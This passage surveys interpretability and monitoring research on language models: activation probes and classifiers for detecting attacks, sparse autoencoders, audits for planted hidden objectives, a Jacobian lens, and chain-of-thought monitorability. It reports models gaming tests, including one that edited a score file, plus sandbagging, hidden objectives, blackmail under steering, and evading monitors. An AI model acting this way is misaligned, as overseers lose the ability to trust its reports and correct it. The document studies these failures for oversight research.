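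The main difficulty for Kramár and colleagues was the length of the requests. A probe scores each token, and these scores have to be combined. Averaging works for short requests but can fail on long ones. If 10 tokens of a request score 5 each and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94 and the probe raises no alarm. Taking the highest score would catch this request, but it also causes false alarms. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring high, 63% of harmless 1,000-token texts will contain at least one high score. As a compromise, the researchers took weighted averages over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and used the highest average.

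The table compares three kinds of probe with three language models given only the text. The long requests were mostly computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary requests | False alarms, long ordinary requests | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
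| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% | 21.93% |
| Probe, highest window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 2.21% |

The weighted error also covers several harder sets of requests. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. A million short ordinary requests would produce about 7,000 false alarms with the best window probe and 3,000 with Flash. Sommer and Paxson described the same burden for intrusion detectors.

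The two larger language models, which read only the text, did somewhat better than the probes. (The paper states that a variant of the window probe beats all the language models, but its own results give that variant an error of 2.50%.) The probes cost more than 10,000 times less to run. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has put probes informed by this work into Gemini. None of the classifiers, whether they read activations or text, came close to catching every deliberately disguised request.

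Anthropic had started with classifiers that read only text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes these as language models trained to screen requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and raised the cost of running it by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a probe that reads the activations from every layer while the model writes its answer. They trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens so that a single odd token can't trigger it. When the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a text classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

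| System | Reads | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | text | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier | text | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | text | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | activations and text | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clear gain is again in computation, which fell to an eighth of what the least demanding text-only system needed. The gain in security is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe. They would have found one or two at the rate of the two text-only systems above it, so the difference could easily be chance. Those two systems also refused slightly fewer ordinary requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the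 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement did not come from the probe.

One of their experiments suggests that activations contain information the text classifiers miss. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with that classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. This is probably because the probe's scores matched the text classifier's less closely than the two text classifiers' scores matched each other.

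These probes are more a by-product of explanation research than explanations themselves. When a probe raises an alarm, the security team learns that a request's activations resemble those of known attacks, but gets no reason that an analyst could check or a refused customer could contest.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe is no help to a developer who doesn't know what to look for. In 2023, two groups of researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models for this purpose. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Nobody labels the items in advance. In a common version, training minimises

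$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \quad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

x is the activation vector, f lists how strongly each dictionary item is present, and x̂ is the vector rebuilt from those items. The matrices W and constants b are the parameters. The first term of L penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total strength of the items, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

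Suppose the vector is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions rebuild the vector exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third direction alone rebuilds it with a strength of 5. The penalty favours the second solution, which uses one direction instead of two.

The items are called features, but they are directions in the activations, not parts of the input. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and describes what they have in common. Gurnee and colleagues examined a dictionary with a million features for one layer of a model. One feature, labelled "numeric constraints and ranges", was active on phrases such as "strictly positive". Another was active on the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

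Both steps can go wrong. A label is a guess from examples, so it may be too broad or miss some of the feature's uses. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, which doesn't guarantee that each feature matches one concept in the model. Gurnee and colleagues call such features an imperfect decomposition.

### The search for a planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment that was both a debugging exercise and a security test. They taught a language model that the software grading its answers had certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and trained it to cater to those biases while hiding this from users. Four teams who did not know about this objective then investigated the model, either with access to its internals or only by exchanging text with it. Three teams found the objective.

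This is better evidence than most of the earlier user studies offer, because the investigators had to work out what was wrong. But four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and the same people can't repeat the search once they know the answer. The experiment also produced methods that don't require access to the model's internals. In one, the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because training a model not to reveal a secret in its replies may not stop it from revealing the secret when it writes as the user.

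Sheshadri and colleagues made the search repeatable. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3, covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and cheating on programming tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations or with invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to disclose it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool, and then had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It investigated each target 16 times with each tool.

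With chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools also used only text. Each had a helper model write many varied prompts, run them on the target and return the answers. The best one, which had the target continue raw text outside a conversation, raised the success rate to 58.0%. The other two reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

Tools that read or changed the activations did worse. On the easiest group of models, five such tools averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools scored 3 to 4 points lower than chat alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group. One tool added a direction associated with honesty to the activations, and success fell to 22.3%, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

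The exceptions included a model that was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The investigator exposed this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder added, because features about regulation and criticism of government suggested what to ask. With either of two text tools, however, the investigator exposed it in 15 runs. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder returned a good clue, a feature about the format of programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

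The benchmark is not conclusive evidence against internal access. Without the helper model, the three text tools did no better than chat, so much of their advantage came from the helper rather than from reading text. The best text tool had models continue documents, which suited those trained on documents. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. A more capable investigator might also make better use of clues from the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident in ordinary training.

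In a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, reading text alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, though it doesn't follow that reading activations would have done better.

### Words in the activations

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a cheaper tool in July 2026. Their Jacobian lens describes an activation vector as a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to write, either now or later. It uses gradients, like the saliency maps of 2013, but averages them over many texts:

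$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here h with subscripts ℓ and t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and token t. The gradient measures how a small change in this vector would alter the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one. The average is taken over token positions in 1,000 texts. To read a vector, one multiplies it by the matrix J, rescales it, and applies W_U, the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer's vector into a score for every token it can write. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

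Averaging removes effects that depend on one context. If a pattern raises the score of "fake" by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, the average is 0 and the word doesn't appear. If the pattern raises the score by 1 almost everywhere, the word appears. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly, without J, as if all layers encoded words the same way.

The researchers tried the new lens on the model from the 2025 experiment. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" were consistently among the top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when they used the new lens on a model without the hidden objective, or when they used the logit lens on the model that had it. The new lens is a real improvement on the logit lens, which also reads activations. But the researchers knew the objective and counted the two words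 that matched it. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have seen those words in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might have passed over them. Engineers who looked at heat maps without suspecting the hospital tag had the same problem.

Developers now also use such tools to check models before release. They publish their test results in a document called a system card. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 discusses a case in which testers gave the model fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's reply ignored these results and reported invented research news instead. Judging from the text alone, the model might have failed to read the results. But the top words from the lens included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had classified the search results as an attempt to manipulate it.

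Access to the model's internals added less in one case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that held the score. While it wrote the false values, the lens showed the word "manipulation". This is evidence that the edit was not an innocent mistake, but anyone reading the transcript could see the edit without the lens.

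In a third test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. In 71% of those runs it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, so the text alone would have raised the suspicion that it saw the scenario as fake. Access to the model's internals let the researchers test whether this affected the outcome. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early on, so they removed the directions for these and similar words from the activations. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In the rest it still declined, usually on ethical grounds. Knowledge of a model's internals can likewise help somebody weaken its safeguards.

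Striking transcripts are easy to select, and Nadeem and colleagues had warned against choosing examples this way in security research. One broader test covered about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6. Another tool that reads activations had marked 198 of them as showing unspoken awareness of a test. In a sample that included all 198, a score based on the lens separated the marked positions from the others with an AUC of 0.853. The two tools therefore agree fairly well, but neither provides ground truth.

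Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens is enough to monitor a model. It can name only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words, and some of the lists it produces make no sense. They also found that well-practised tasks, such as continuing a text in Spanish, don't depend on the patterns the lens reads. A bad habit that training had reinforced often enough might not depend on them either. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, although the company released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

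### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. Anyone can read it without special tools, which makes it the most convenient explanation of a model's answer. MYCIN's explanations were also in plain English, but they showed the rules the program was running. A chain of thought is more text from the same network, and it is not guaranteed to include everything that influenced the answer.

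The blackmail test provides some evidence that a model's written reasoning can be faithful. When the researchers removed the internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The remark depended on the same patterns that affected the model's behaviour.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, suggests that the reasons a model gives after an answer can be unreliable. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made it begin its reply with the option it had rejected. It went on to argue for that option 88% of the time. The word "BUT" stood out in the activations just after the forced choice, but the objection did not appear in the text. When they forced a plain factual error in the same way, or a choice that obviously didn't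 fit the person described, the model argued for it only 3% of the time. The setting is artificial, but the experiment shows that a model can argue fluently for a choice it would not have made.

Companies rely on language models' written reasoning for security as well as debugging, because automated monitors can search it for signs of sabotage or deceit. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, helped write a paper that described it as a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI systems, according to Gizmodo.

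In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this kind of oversight had become harder. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for the new model GPT-6 Astra, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that monitorability decreased for most lengths of output. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the model's control over its reasoning rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

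OpenAI adds that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that the model hid encoded reasoning in ordinary text, and Astra behaved better than Sol in its other tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra wrote less of its reasoning down.

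The cause of the decrease is unclear. Forkast blames the less legible reasoning on Astra's looped design, which sends activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before the model writes a token, so it can do more work without writing anything down. Several of the safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning open to monitoring.

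OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's chain of thought. Tools that read activations are an obvious candidate, but in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark they helped least on the models trained most strongly not to confess.
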